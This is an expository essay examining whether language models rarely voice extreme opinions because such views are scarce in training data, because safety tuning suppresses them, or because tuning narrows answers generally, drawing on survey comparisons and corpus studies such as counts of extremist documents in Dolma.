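# Why Language Models Rarely Give Extreme Opinions: Scarce Training Data or Safety Tuning

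## What counts as an extreme opinion, and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies turn these models into chatbots, which people ask about everything, including divisive issues. The chatbots seldom take a position near either end of the range of opinions people hold. This may be because the text that models learn from contains few such positions, because developers trained the models not to express them, or because the training that turns a model into an assistant narrows its answers on every subject, contested or not.

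In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 American adults, interviewers asked whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain ones, or under none. People who chose the middle answer then said whether they meant most circumstances or only a few. The most common answer was legal under any circumstances (33%), followed by legal in a few (32%), a complete ban (17%), and legal under most (15%). Half of the sample therefore chose one end of the scale or the other, and the least common answer was in the middle. Gallup's own write-up, *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026), makes this easy to miss because it combines the four answers into two groups of 48% and 49%.

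Suppose a chatbot gets the same question about abortion a thousand times. Calling it "rarely extreme" could mean that its default answer, the one it gives when the prompt names no viewpoint, is moderate. It might say that abortion should be legal with some limits. Or the chatbot might lay out the main positions and choose none. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposal for AI systems that serve people with differing values, call a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Such a reply mentions a complete ban without endorsing it, so anyone who counts extreme opinions has to decide whether to count a mention.

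A second meaning concerns the thousand replies together. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the replies matched the Gallup sample, about 330 would favour legality under any circumstances and 170 a complete ban. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that matches a population this way "distributionally pluralistic". They do not recommend such a model everywhere, because it would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. A chatbot that is rarely extreme in this sense might not give either answer even once in a thousand tries.

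Finally, the phrase can mean that the model will not argue an extreme position on request. For example, a user who asks for the best case for a complete ban may get a refusal, or an essay that keeps conceding the other side's points. Steerability is how faithfully a model expresses a viewpoint that the prompt requests, and a model can be steerable even if its default answers express a narrow range of views. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of steering failure. In a "can't" failure, the model does not recognise which answer fits the viewpoint; in a "won't" failure, it recognises the answer but does not give it.

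### Extreme opinions, minority views and extremist text

An extreme opinion is a position near the end of the range that people hold on a question. It is not always a minority view, which is a position that few people hold, whether extreme or moderate. In the abortion poll, 55% of Democrats chose legality under any circumstances, which is an end of the scale, while the fewest chose the moderate answer "most circumstances". Some positions are both extreme and unpopular. In YouGov's *More Americans oppose than support a proposal to increase vetting procedures*, 12% of Americans wanted legal immigration reduced to zero.

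The share of people who give extreme answers depends a lot on how the pollster words the question. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about abortion on a scale from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases. Legal in all cases was chosen by 23% and illegal in all cases by 11%, a total of 34%, compared with Gallup's 50%. When Gallup (2026) asked in June whether immigration should stay at its present level, increase or decrease, a respondent who wanted none at all could only answer "decrease". A language model's answer to the same question could not have shown an extreme opinion either, however the model was trained.

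Extremist text, which promotes an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance, is a narrower category than extreme opinion. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) uses three definitions of extremism. The British government defines it as an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims, for instance, to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. Berger, an extremism researcher, defines it as the belief that one's own group can succeed only through hostile action against another. Schmid, another extremism researcher, lists its traits, including intolerance and a preference for violence over persuasion.

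The boundaries are hard to apply. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 documents that language models had flagged as extremist in a training corpus and judged that only ten were, including two that called for violence. Six contained hate speech but no extremist narrative. Four were news reports, and another four were highly partisan or violent in tone without being extremist. One text was written to make extremist ideas look normal, and writers of such texts often take care not to break any platform's rules.

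Evidence about one class therefore does not automatically apply to another. A plea to abolish all limits on immigration is an extreme opinion but need not be hateful, so a filter against hate speech may leave it in the training data. A model that refuses to write propaganda for a violent group may still readily argue for abolishing those limits. A view that is unpopular in polls may also be common in writing, because a few prolific authors can produce a lot of text.

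### From web pages to a chatbot

Commercial developers describe their training only in outline. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for example, lists the broad types of text used to train Claude Opus 5 and gives the total as more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). But the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a good guide to where in training an opinion could disappear.

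The first stage is collecting and filtering text. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A blocklist removed spam and adult sites, and rules about length, repetition and language removed many more documents. Together, these filters cut the collection by 84.6%. Removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion documents. A classifier, whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, scored each document for quality. The team drew more heavily on high-scoring pages and on subjects such as science and software. This process can remove extreme opinions even though nobody targets them. An angry forum post may score badly for its style, a manifesto copied across a thousand websites appears only once after deduplication, and giving science a larger share leaves less room for political argument.

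The next step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training reduces the quantity −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaged over many examples, this quantity is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten writers finish a sentence one way and the tenth finishes it differently, the best prediction gives the two endings probabilities of 90% and 10%. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expect pretraining to reproduce views roughly in proportion to how often people write them, so views that are rarely written down get very little probability.

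This stage produces a base model, but its training text may already include examples of how an assistant should answer. Ettinger and colleagues finished their base model with additional training that included 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, and questions with answers. About 1.1 billion of those tokens came from an existing collection of example answers for assistants. A base model can therefore pick up some of an assistant's manner before tuning begins, so comparing it with its tuned version may understate the effect of such examples.

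Post-training, or tuning, covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Researchers disagree about how deeply it changes the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches format and style. If this is right, a tuned model might internally represent a position that never appears in its answers.

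Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model saw in training, explains that SFT keeps the next-token objective but applies it to pairs of prompts and responses, so the model learns to imitate the responses. If the example answers to political questions are all balanced, the model learns to give balanced answers. Dierking and colleagues note that, in the limit, SFT gives the example answer a probability of one and the alternatives a probability of zero. Developers also choose which examples to exclude. The Olmo team discarded some whose step-by-step reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

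Preference optimisation then tunes the model towards answers that raters or a reward model prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices as a score, and further training raises the scores of the language model's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. If raters even slightly prefer cautious answers, the model may stop giving any other kind, because strong optimisation magnifies small differences in score.

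A language model can take the place of human raters. For the Olmo 3 version that reasons before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers from a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model. Olmo could therefore also pick up the larger model's habits on political questions. In a final round of reinforcement learning, automatic checks scored mathematics and code, while another language model graded open-ended conversation. A grader that gave one-sided answers lower scores would also make extreme opinions less common.

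Safety tuning, the part of post-training meant to stop harmful or controversial output, happens within the stages of this sequence rather than as a separate one. In the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, safety prompts made up about 4% of the SFT examples and 6% of the DPO pairs. They can teach the model to refuse, which means declining to give the content or opinion the user asked for. If the model learns to refuse controversial requests as well as dangerous ones, it will also refuse to give extreme opinions.

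When developers put a trained model into a product, they can add filters that block questions or replies, and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that precedes each conversation. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two products with identical model weights (the numbers set during training). Only Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards do not concern opinions, but a filter on political content could work in the same way, keeping an extreme opinion out of the product even though the model had produced it.

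### The answer distribution and three explanations

An answer distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to each possible answer to a question. The invented figures below are for a five-point question about the level of legal immigration.

| | Stop it | Reduce it | Keep it as it is | Increase it | Remove all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
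| Model A | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Model B | 2% | 18% | 60% | 18% | 2% |

Both models have the same average position and the same most likely answer, "keep it as it is". A researcher who recorded only that answer would find no difference between them, but model A has a 30% chance of giving an answer at one of the two extremes, and model B has a 4% chance. Over twenty replies, model A is almost certain to give at least one extreme answer, while the chance for model B is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

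Software settings also affect how often a model gives extreme answers. Many products sample at a "temperature" *T* below 1, which means they raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to total 100%. At 0.6, the value Ettinger and colleagues used to test their tuned models, the share of model A's answers at the ends of the scale falls from 30% to 24%, though the model itself is unchanged.

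Researchers can measure such a distribution directly. Dierking and colleagues measure how likely the first token of the reply is to be each option's label, and present the options in both orders so that position does not distort the result. For free-form replies, a second language model rates each one on a seven-point scale. Naming a viewpoint in the prompt changes the distribution, and in a steerable model most of the probability moves to the answer that fits that viewpoint.

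There are three competing explanations for why language models rarely give extreme opinions. The scarcity explanation is that these opinions are rare in the training text. If so, the base model would already give them little probability, and tuning could lower it only slightly.

The suppression explanation is that the model has learned extreme opinions, but safety tuning stops it from stating them. If this is correct, the base model would assign substantial probability to extreme opinions, and they would disappear from the assistant's answers, mainly on sensitive subjects.

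According to the narrowing explanation, tuning makes a model favour the most preferred answer to any kind of question, so extreme opinions disappear along with other less preferred answers. If this is right, answers should also become less varied where none could offend anyone, such as when a model suggests names for a cat.

More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model, but they call for different remedies. If scarcity is the cause, Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from the population that the model ought to represent. That takes a lot of computing time. Ettinger and colleagues needed roughly 56 days to train their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. If tuning is the cause, the new data could be wasted, because the same tuning would remove the same opinions again.

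The right change to tuning also depends on the cause. If the cause is suppression, a developer could rewrite the safety examples so that they no longer train the model to refuse questions that are merely controversial. This would do little against general narrowing, which requires changing the training objective. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target share for each perspective and penalising the model when its answers drift from it.

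Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy because it needs no training. When Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than before, Anthropic largely fixed the problem with an updated system prompt while it worked on changes to the training of future models. A new prompt can help with extreme opinions only if the model is still able to express them, and it may never have learned to if such opinions were scarce in its training data.

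## How moderate language models' stated opinions are

The first large study of this question found that models' answers lacked variety more than they lacked strong views. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters, excluding the option to refuse, with the answers of American respondents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. People's answers vary far more, even within one party and on subjects as divisive as gun rights.

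To find out whose answer the model was giving, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's answers until almost everyone in the group appeared to hold its most common view. The model's answers converged on the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. It approved of President Joe Biden with a probability of about 99%, which the researchers describe as close to a caricature.

The most common answer can be extreme, as it was in Gallup's abortion poll, so a model that always gives it is not necessarily moderate. Refusals do not explain the result, because some tuned models refused only 1–2% of the time in this multiple-choice format, even though developers encourage them not to take sides on contentious issues. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the same models may behave differently in open-ended conversation, which is how most people use them.

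### Whether chatbots pull users towards the centre

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, published an analysis suggesting that chatbots make their users more moderate. According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and had each chatbot discuss them several times with simulated users. Half of the simulated users had beliefs drawn from real Americans, and the other half had no stated politics. Grok pushed users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed them towards the centre-left. On average, all of the chatbots moved hardliners on both sides towards more moderate views.

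James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), objected to how Burn-Murdoch calculated this movement. The simulated user's final position was a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). Burn-Murdoch cited an experiment in *Science* to support the weights, but that experiment tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and it did not find a uniform shift of 20%. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model's reaction to another shows how a voter would react, and points out that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Burn-Murdoch had at least a partial answer to this last point, since Hvylya reports that the pattern held even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings.

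Much of the result follows from the formula. On a scale from 1 to 5, a user who starts at 5 and gets a reply of 3 ends at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. A reply of 1, the opposite extreme, would bring the same user to 4.2, so an extreme chatbot would appear to moderate this user even more. The chatbots' own positions are informative, but the 0.2 weight, which sets how far a reply moves the user, is an assumption.

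An experiment with real people suggests that ordinary conversations may have no such effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans to consider policy proposals, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. Models instructed to argue one side changed people's answers by about 10 percentage points more than models without such instructions. The researchers detected no movement towards the models' positions when the models simply discussed the topic. Chats this short can't show what years of use might do.

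### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers now use language models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents, and audits of this practice measure how much the answers vary. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job, and had the models answer a 68-item questionnaire about work as those people. The models' answers fell at the ends of the rating scale less often than the employees' did, by 22 percentage points on average, and at the midpoint more often, by 17 percentage points. Answers within a single questionnaire also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points for models and 1.19 for people.

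This happened even though the prompt told the models to use the full range of the scale. In pilot runs without that instruction, several models answered 3 out of 5 by default. Showing them real people's answers as examples did not close the gap. The questionnaire asked about topics such as work engagement and attitudes to change, where strong agreement was unlikely to offend anyone, so safety tuning is not an obvious cause. But the models were imitating particular people, and the models' default opinions may not follow the same pattern.

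*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on a subject even further from politics, instant noodles. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties had said what they would buy under 12 promotions, and the models answered the same questions from the respondents' profiles. Nobody had released the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The model that best matched the average number of packs was off by only 0.7, but its answers would have had to move by an average of 1.8 packs to match the human distribution. Repeating the pooled human answers under every promotion would have given a distance of just 0.64 packs, and no model beat that. The models' averages changed with the promotions, but their answers did not reproduce the spread or tails of the human answers.

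Uncommon answers also disappeared from a simpler question, which asked whether respondents would buy any noodles at all. People declined about 5% of the time, but four of the ten models never did. Several models reproduced the shares of the three brands well, which may have been easier because the prompt listed each respondent's brand preferences as percentages.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten recent models 53 questions on social and political values from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, without assigning a persona. Consistency varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 on 54%, and DeepSeek V4 on only 15%. A person asked the same question 20 times would also mostly repeat the same answer, so consistency is not a fault in itself, but a chatbot talks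 to millions of people, who may all hear the same opinion.

### Moderate averages and partisan answers

A model can look moderate on average without giving a single moderate answer. Political scientists distinguish three kinds of voters who can end up in the middle of a left–right scale: those who hold no opinions, those whose opinions are mostly near the centre, and those who hold strong liberal opinions on some issues and strong conservative opinions on others. In the invented example below, 1 is the most liberal position on an issue and 5 the most conservative.

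| | Health care | Climate | Policing | Abortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Model D has the same average as model C, but all of its opinions are extreme. Burn-Murdoch's formula gives the same average result for both models across the four issues. A user who started at 5 on every issue would finish at an average of 4.6 after talking to either model, and a user who started at 1 would finish at an average of 1.4.

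Aldahoul and colleagues argue that real language models resemble model D. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as a judge, and answer 46 policy questions as a voter, then placed them on the same scales as real legislators, judges and voters. How moderate the models looked depended on the comparison. Among legislators, they were spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. Among voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

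The differences grew when the researchers separated the survey questions by issue. About half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Positions to the left of strong Democrats were especially common on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two averages. Some models combined strong positions from both sides. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

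These results challenge the idea that models are centrists, but the claim that opposing positions cancel out fits some of the tests better than others. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each liberal survey answer as −1 and each conservative one as +1, then calculated the variance, which is 0 when all answers are on one side and 1 when they split evenly. Models averaged 0.60, almost the same as strong partisans (0.61), while the median voter scored 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means about 82% of answers are on the same side. On surveys, the typical model therefore looks more like a consistent liberal than like model D.

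For court cases, by contrast, the median variance was 0.99, meaning that models sided with each party's appointees almost equally often. For bills, it was 0.66. Both figures were well above those for real justices and legislators, who seldom broke with their own side. The researchers note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which vote is the conservative one. Some of the balance may therefore come from models failing to recognise which party each side aligns with, rather than from strong opinions in both directions.

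Being further left than the average strong Democrat is also less extreme than it sounds, because the survey questions allowed only two answers, such as "support" and "oppose". Suppose that 80% of strong Democrats support each of five health measures. On average they support four of the five, so a model that supports all five is to the left of that average, even though each of its answers matches that of most strong Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues had found the same pattern in text-davinci-003, which gave a group's majority view with near-certainty. Aldahoul and colleagues are right that only a minority of American voters hold positions this far left, but their data cannot show whether a model would choose the far end of a graded scale.

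The researchers also tested more natural conversations, and most of the replies did not take a side. They gave five newer models political questions that people had really asked ChatGPT, and had three other language models judge the replies. The judges rated 81% of the original ChatGPT replies as neutral, compared with 64% to 80% for the newer models. Similar net leans can hide differences in how often models take sides. Grok 4.1 Fast's liberal replies outnumbered its conservative ones by 7 percentage points, close to the 6 points for the original replies, but it took a side in 34% of conversations, compared with 19% for the originals. The judges often disagreed with each other, and their labels did not record how strongly a reply leaned.

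### One-sided answers to yes-or-no questions

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how consistently language models take one side of a debate. The benchmark covers 107 disputed issues from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. On each issue, a model had to choose between two positions and was asked 15 times in each of six neutral wordings. For 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. On 21 issues, including school book bans and employer vaccine mandates, all five models tested on the full set agreed almost unanimously.

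This supports the finding that models give less varied answers than people, because anyone who holds the other view on those 21 issues would almost never get it as an answer. It is weak evidence of how extreme the models' opinions are, since one of the 21 issues was whether golf is a sport. The answers were less lopsided in most combinations, and some models firmly took opposite sides on 12 issues.

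Part of this firmness may come from how the questions were set up. All five models chose the "pro" position on more than half of the issues, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 79%. A model that tends to answer yes can appear to hold strong opinions on unrelated subjects. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, refused to choose in 83% of its answers on gun control and 74% on reparations for slavery. These refusals disappeared when Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the prompt, even balanced ones.

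### What rating scales create and hide

Forcing a choice can hide moderation, because a chatbot that would normally lay out both sides of a debate has to pick one and is recorded as holding a firm opinion. The wording of the task can also affect whether models give an opinion at all. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several refused to take a position on many questions. The models that still answered most of the questions gave largely the same answers as they had in the voter role. The voter role therefore drew opinions from models that might otherwise have given none, but it did not create the political lean.

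A graded scale can have the opposite effect and make answers look moderate. Survey researchers call habits such as agreeing with every statement or choosing the middle box, whatever the question, "response styles". Wightman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint. A 3 out of 5 might reflect a moderate opinion, no opinion, or a habit of answering 3. Habit is a plausible explanation because the models overused the midpoint on the work questionnaire, where the subjects had no political centre to aim for.

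Common ways of scoring a model's agreement with people also favor midpoint answers. If respondents are spread evenly over a five-point scale, an answer of 3 differs from theirs by 1.2 points on average, while an answer of 1 or 5 differs by 2. A model that always answered 3 would therefore seem to represent the public better than one that gave definite opinions. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest agreement scores among the ten models, perhaps partly because of their midpoint answers.

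How moderate a model appears also depends on how researchers count its refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the European survey prompts, and Mistral Large refused less than 1%. If researchers leave refusals out, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they calculated their distributions, they measure only the opinions a model states. If they count a refusal as neutral, the same model looks more moderate.

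### The pattern left to explain

Language models lean liberal on American policy questions, often strongly, and a model with a moderate overall score can still give partisan answers. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that they are political centrists. On a single question, though, a typical model gives a narrower range of answers than a human population would, and uncommon answers become rarer or vanish. The answer it favours may be in the middle or firmly on one side. If it is firmly on one side, the views missing from the model's output include moderate ones as well as those at the opposite extreme.

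The evidence for this narrower range is good but uneven. The clearest measurements of models avoiding the ends of a scale come from questions about work, while the largest political comparison used questions with only two answers. Most political replies in open conversation are neutral, so stated extreme opinions are uncommon there too. The range of positions a model will argue on request is a separate matter. Any explanation has to account for lost variety in noodle purchases as well as in politics, and for why the remaining political answers are mostly liberal.

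## The case that extreme views are rare in the training data

According to the scarcity explanation, language models rarely give extreme opinions because people rarely write them down. Theory and experiments both support a link between a view's share of the training text and how likely the model is to express it. How much of the training text expresses extreme views is less certain, because the available studies count extremist documents and political documents, not extreme opinions.

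### How frequencies become probabilities

Suppose that 1% of texts about immigration call for removing all limits on it, and a model has to predict whether the next text will do so. If the model gives this a probability of *q*, its average loss (the −log *p* quantity that training reduces) is

−0.01 log *q* − 0.99 log(1 − *q*).

With natural logarithms, the loss is lowest, at 0.056, when *q* is exactly 1%. It rises to 0.070 if the model gives the view a probability of 0.1%, to 0.127 if the model gives it 10%, and to infinity if the model gives it zero. Pretraining therefore corrects a model that gives a rare view too little probability as well as one that gives it too much.

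Real models predict tokens rather than positions, and writers can express the same position in many ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that the result also holds for groups of responses. They multiply the probability of every response in a group by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to total 100%. If the model gives the group more or less probability than its share of the text, some factor would reduce the loss, so training can still improve the model. Their group consists of the responses to which the model gives the highest probability. The same algebra applies to responses that share an opinion, as long as the model can distinguish them from the rest.

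Kalai and colleagues also reprint results from OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right, but afterwards the match was worse. These questions had correct answers, so the test is only indirect evidence about opinions.

A more direct test is to change the training text and see whether the output changes. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a small Olmo model on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The models continued prompts from two standard collections, and an automatic tool scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. When 4chan made up 10% of the training data, the average score rose from 41 to 50 on one collection and from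 31 to 46 on the other. Toxicity kept rising until the forum's share reached 20%.

This experiment shows cause and effect, which a comparison of existing models cannot. But toxicity is mostly about insults and tone, and a polite essay can take an extreme position. The scores also did not rise in proportion to 4chan's share of the training data. Models trained without any 4chan posts scored 31 and 41, partly because many of the prompts were meant to draw out toxic replies.

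The probability a model gives very rare text does not exactly match that text's share of the training data. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained language models on text generated by another language model, so that they knew the true probabilities. The newly trained models gave unseen sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

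A view found in 1% of texts might therefore get somewhat less than 1% of the probability. However, LeBrun and colleagues studied small models, and they looked at rare sentences rather than rare opinions, which can be made up of many ordinary sentences. The probability that rare sentences lost also went to garbled text, not to common sentences.

### How a cue changes the probability

The 1% figure applies only when the prompt gives no hint of what kind of text it belongs to. Suppose one forum supplies 0.5% of all texts about immigration, and 60% of its posts call for removing all limits. If the prompt reads like a post from that forum, the best prediction is a 60% chance that the text will call for removing all limits. If it reads like anything else, the chance is about 0.7%. With the same training data, a prompt that resembles the forum's posts makes the view more than 80 times as likely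 as one that doesn't.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) cut passages from web pages in two and had six base models from Google, Meta and Mistral continue the openings. The completed text promoted hate or violence about 1% of the time when the opening was harmless, and 65% of the time when the opening already promoted hate or violence.

The comparison probably overstates the effect. The 65% comes from labeling the opening and continuation together, so a hateful opening with a mild continuation could still count. Mendu and colleagues also cut each passage where they expected the greatest risk of harmful text, so the 1% is not a rate for everyday prompts.

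A cue in the prompt can also make a model's output milder. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that base models produced less toxic text when the prompt was Wikipedia's web address. This happened even in a model trained on documents without their addresses, but the effect was larger in a model that had seen each document's address during most of its training.

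A question to a chatbot also cues the model to imitate a certain kind of text. On the web, polite and informative answers to a stranger's question come from sources such as help pages and encyclopaedias, which rarely endorse extreme views. A model that has learned this pattern would seldom endorse them in reply to a plain question, even if they were common elsewhere in its training text. The scarcity explanation is more plausible as a result, because it requires extreme views to be rare only in text that resembles an assistant's reply. But it is also harder to test, since a count over the whole corpus may not show how rare they are in that text.

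### Extremist documents in Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis counted extremist documents in a random sample of 200,000 from Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI compiled for its Olmo models. They used four language models to classify every document by the British government's definition of extremism, then by Berger's and Schmid's. In a further run, the models classified each document by whether it met any of the three definitions.

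The further run was a check, because a model that applied the definitions correctly should flag more documents under all of them together than under any one. Llama 3.3 failed this check, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 under the combined one. Google's Gemma 4 flagged the fewest of the four models, with 390 documents under the combined definition. GPT-4o mini rechecked those 390 and also flagged 217 of them.

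Mattheis read 30 documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had flagged, ten for each definition. Five of the ten flagged under the British definition were extremist, compared with three for Schmid's and two for Berger's, which mostly picked out hate speech and other hostility between groups. The ten extremist documents and the six containing hate speech make up just over half of the 30. Half of the 217 flagged documents is about 100, so the estimate is roughly 100 in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Leaving out the hate speech would lower it to about 1 in 2,800.

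Nikolaev and Mattheis treat 1 in 2,000 as a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents that the language models rejected. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, since 16 out of 30 is compatible with a true proportion of about 36% to 70%, or 80 to 150 documents in the sample.

Dolma contains roughly 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so a rate of 1 in 2,000 implies about 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, which the researchers say is possible, about 250,000 would remain. These documents are also widely scattered. The 16 Mattheis confirmed came from 16 different websites, and many were comments on message boards or general information sites.

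Nine of the ten extremist documents were right-wing and one was left-wing. None was jihadist, and the only document about jihadist terrorists was a news story. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may remove jihadist material more strictly, because official lists of banned terrorist organisations focus on jihadist groups. Alternatively, the websites in Dolma may contain little such material.

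A sample of ten documents is too small to show that the corpus lacks jihadist text. If one in ten of Dolma's extremist documents were jihadist, a random sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time. Dolma is also an English-language corpus, and jihadist groups publish in many other languages. But if the gap is real, a base model trained on Dolma should be less likely to produce jihadist propaganda than right-wing propaganda, even with a strong cue.

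### Political documents and their direction

Most web pages have nothing to do with politics, so extremist views must be more common in political text than in the training data as a whole. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how much political text there is in the training data of three model families. They sampled documents and used language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

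| Training data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| SFT examples | Tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
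| DPO examples | Tuning of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

On average, 5.4% of pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% of tuning documents. The labels probably understate the left-leaning share, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones when the researchers tested it. The tuning data is also smaller, and its political content is more one-sided. Fewer than 4 in 1,000 of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples lean right, even slightly. Scarcity can therefore affect a model during tuning too, even if no example teaches it to refuse.

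Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored the data by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then dividing by the total. They tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, presenting each statement in 72 ways and collecting 30 answers to each version.

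The correlation between data and models averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the Olmo 3 base model, so the pattern was present before tuning. Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was the only one that was not statistically significant, and many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

This evidence shows the direction of opinions but not how extreme they are. If 80 documents support restricting migration and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6 whether the 80 want a slightly lower quota or a complete stop. The correlation would also be the same if every model score were half the score for its data, so a high correlation does not show that models reproduce the shares of opinion in the text.

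The correlation also doesn't establish that the data caused the models' opinions, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. The pretraining corpora are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably also match a corpus it wasn't trained on. The study is most useful for explaining why models' political answers are mostly liberal, since the training text leans liberal and the base models already do too.

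### A rough estimate for political text

Together, the two studies give an idea of how common extremist views are in political writing. Of every 2,000 documents in Dolma, about one is extremist or hateful and about 120 (6%) lean left or right. That is roughly one extremist or hateful document for every 120 that lean left or right, or 0.8%.

This estimate is rough because the 6% comes from Dolma 3, while Nikolaev and Mattheis sampled an earlier version of Dolma. Some hate speech is neither left-wing nor right-wing, which would make the true share smaller. The 6% also leaves out centrist political writing, so the share among all political documents would be smaller too. But 1 in 2,000 is a lower bound, and a higher rate would increase the share.

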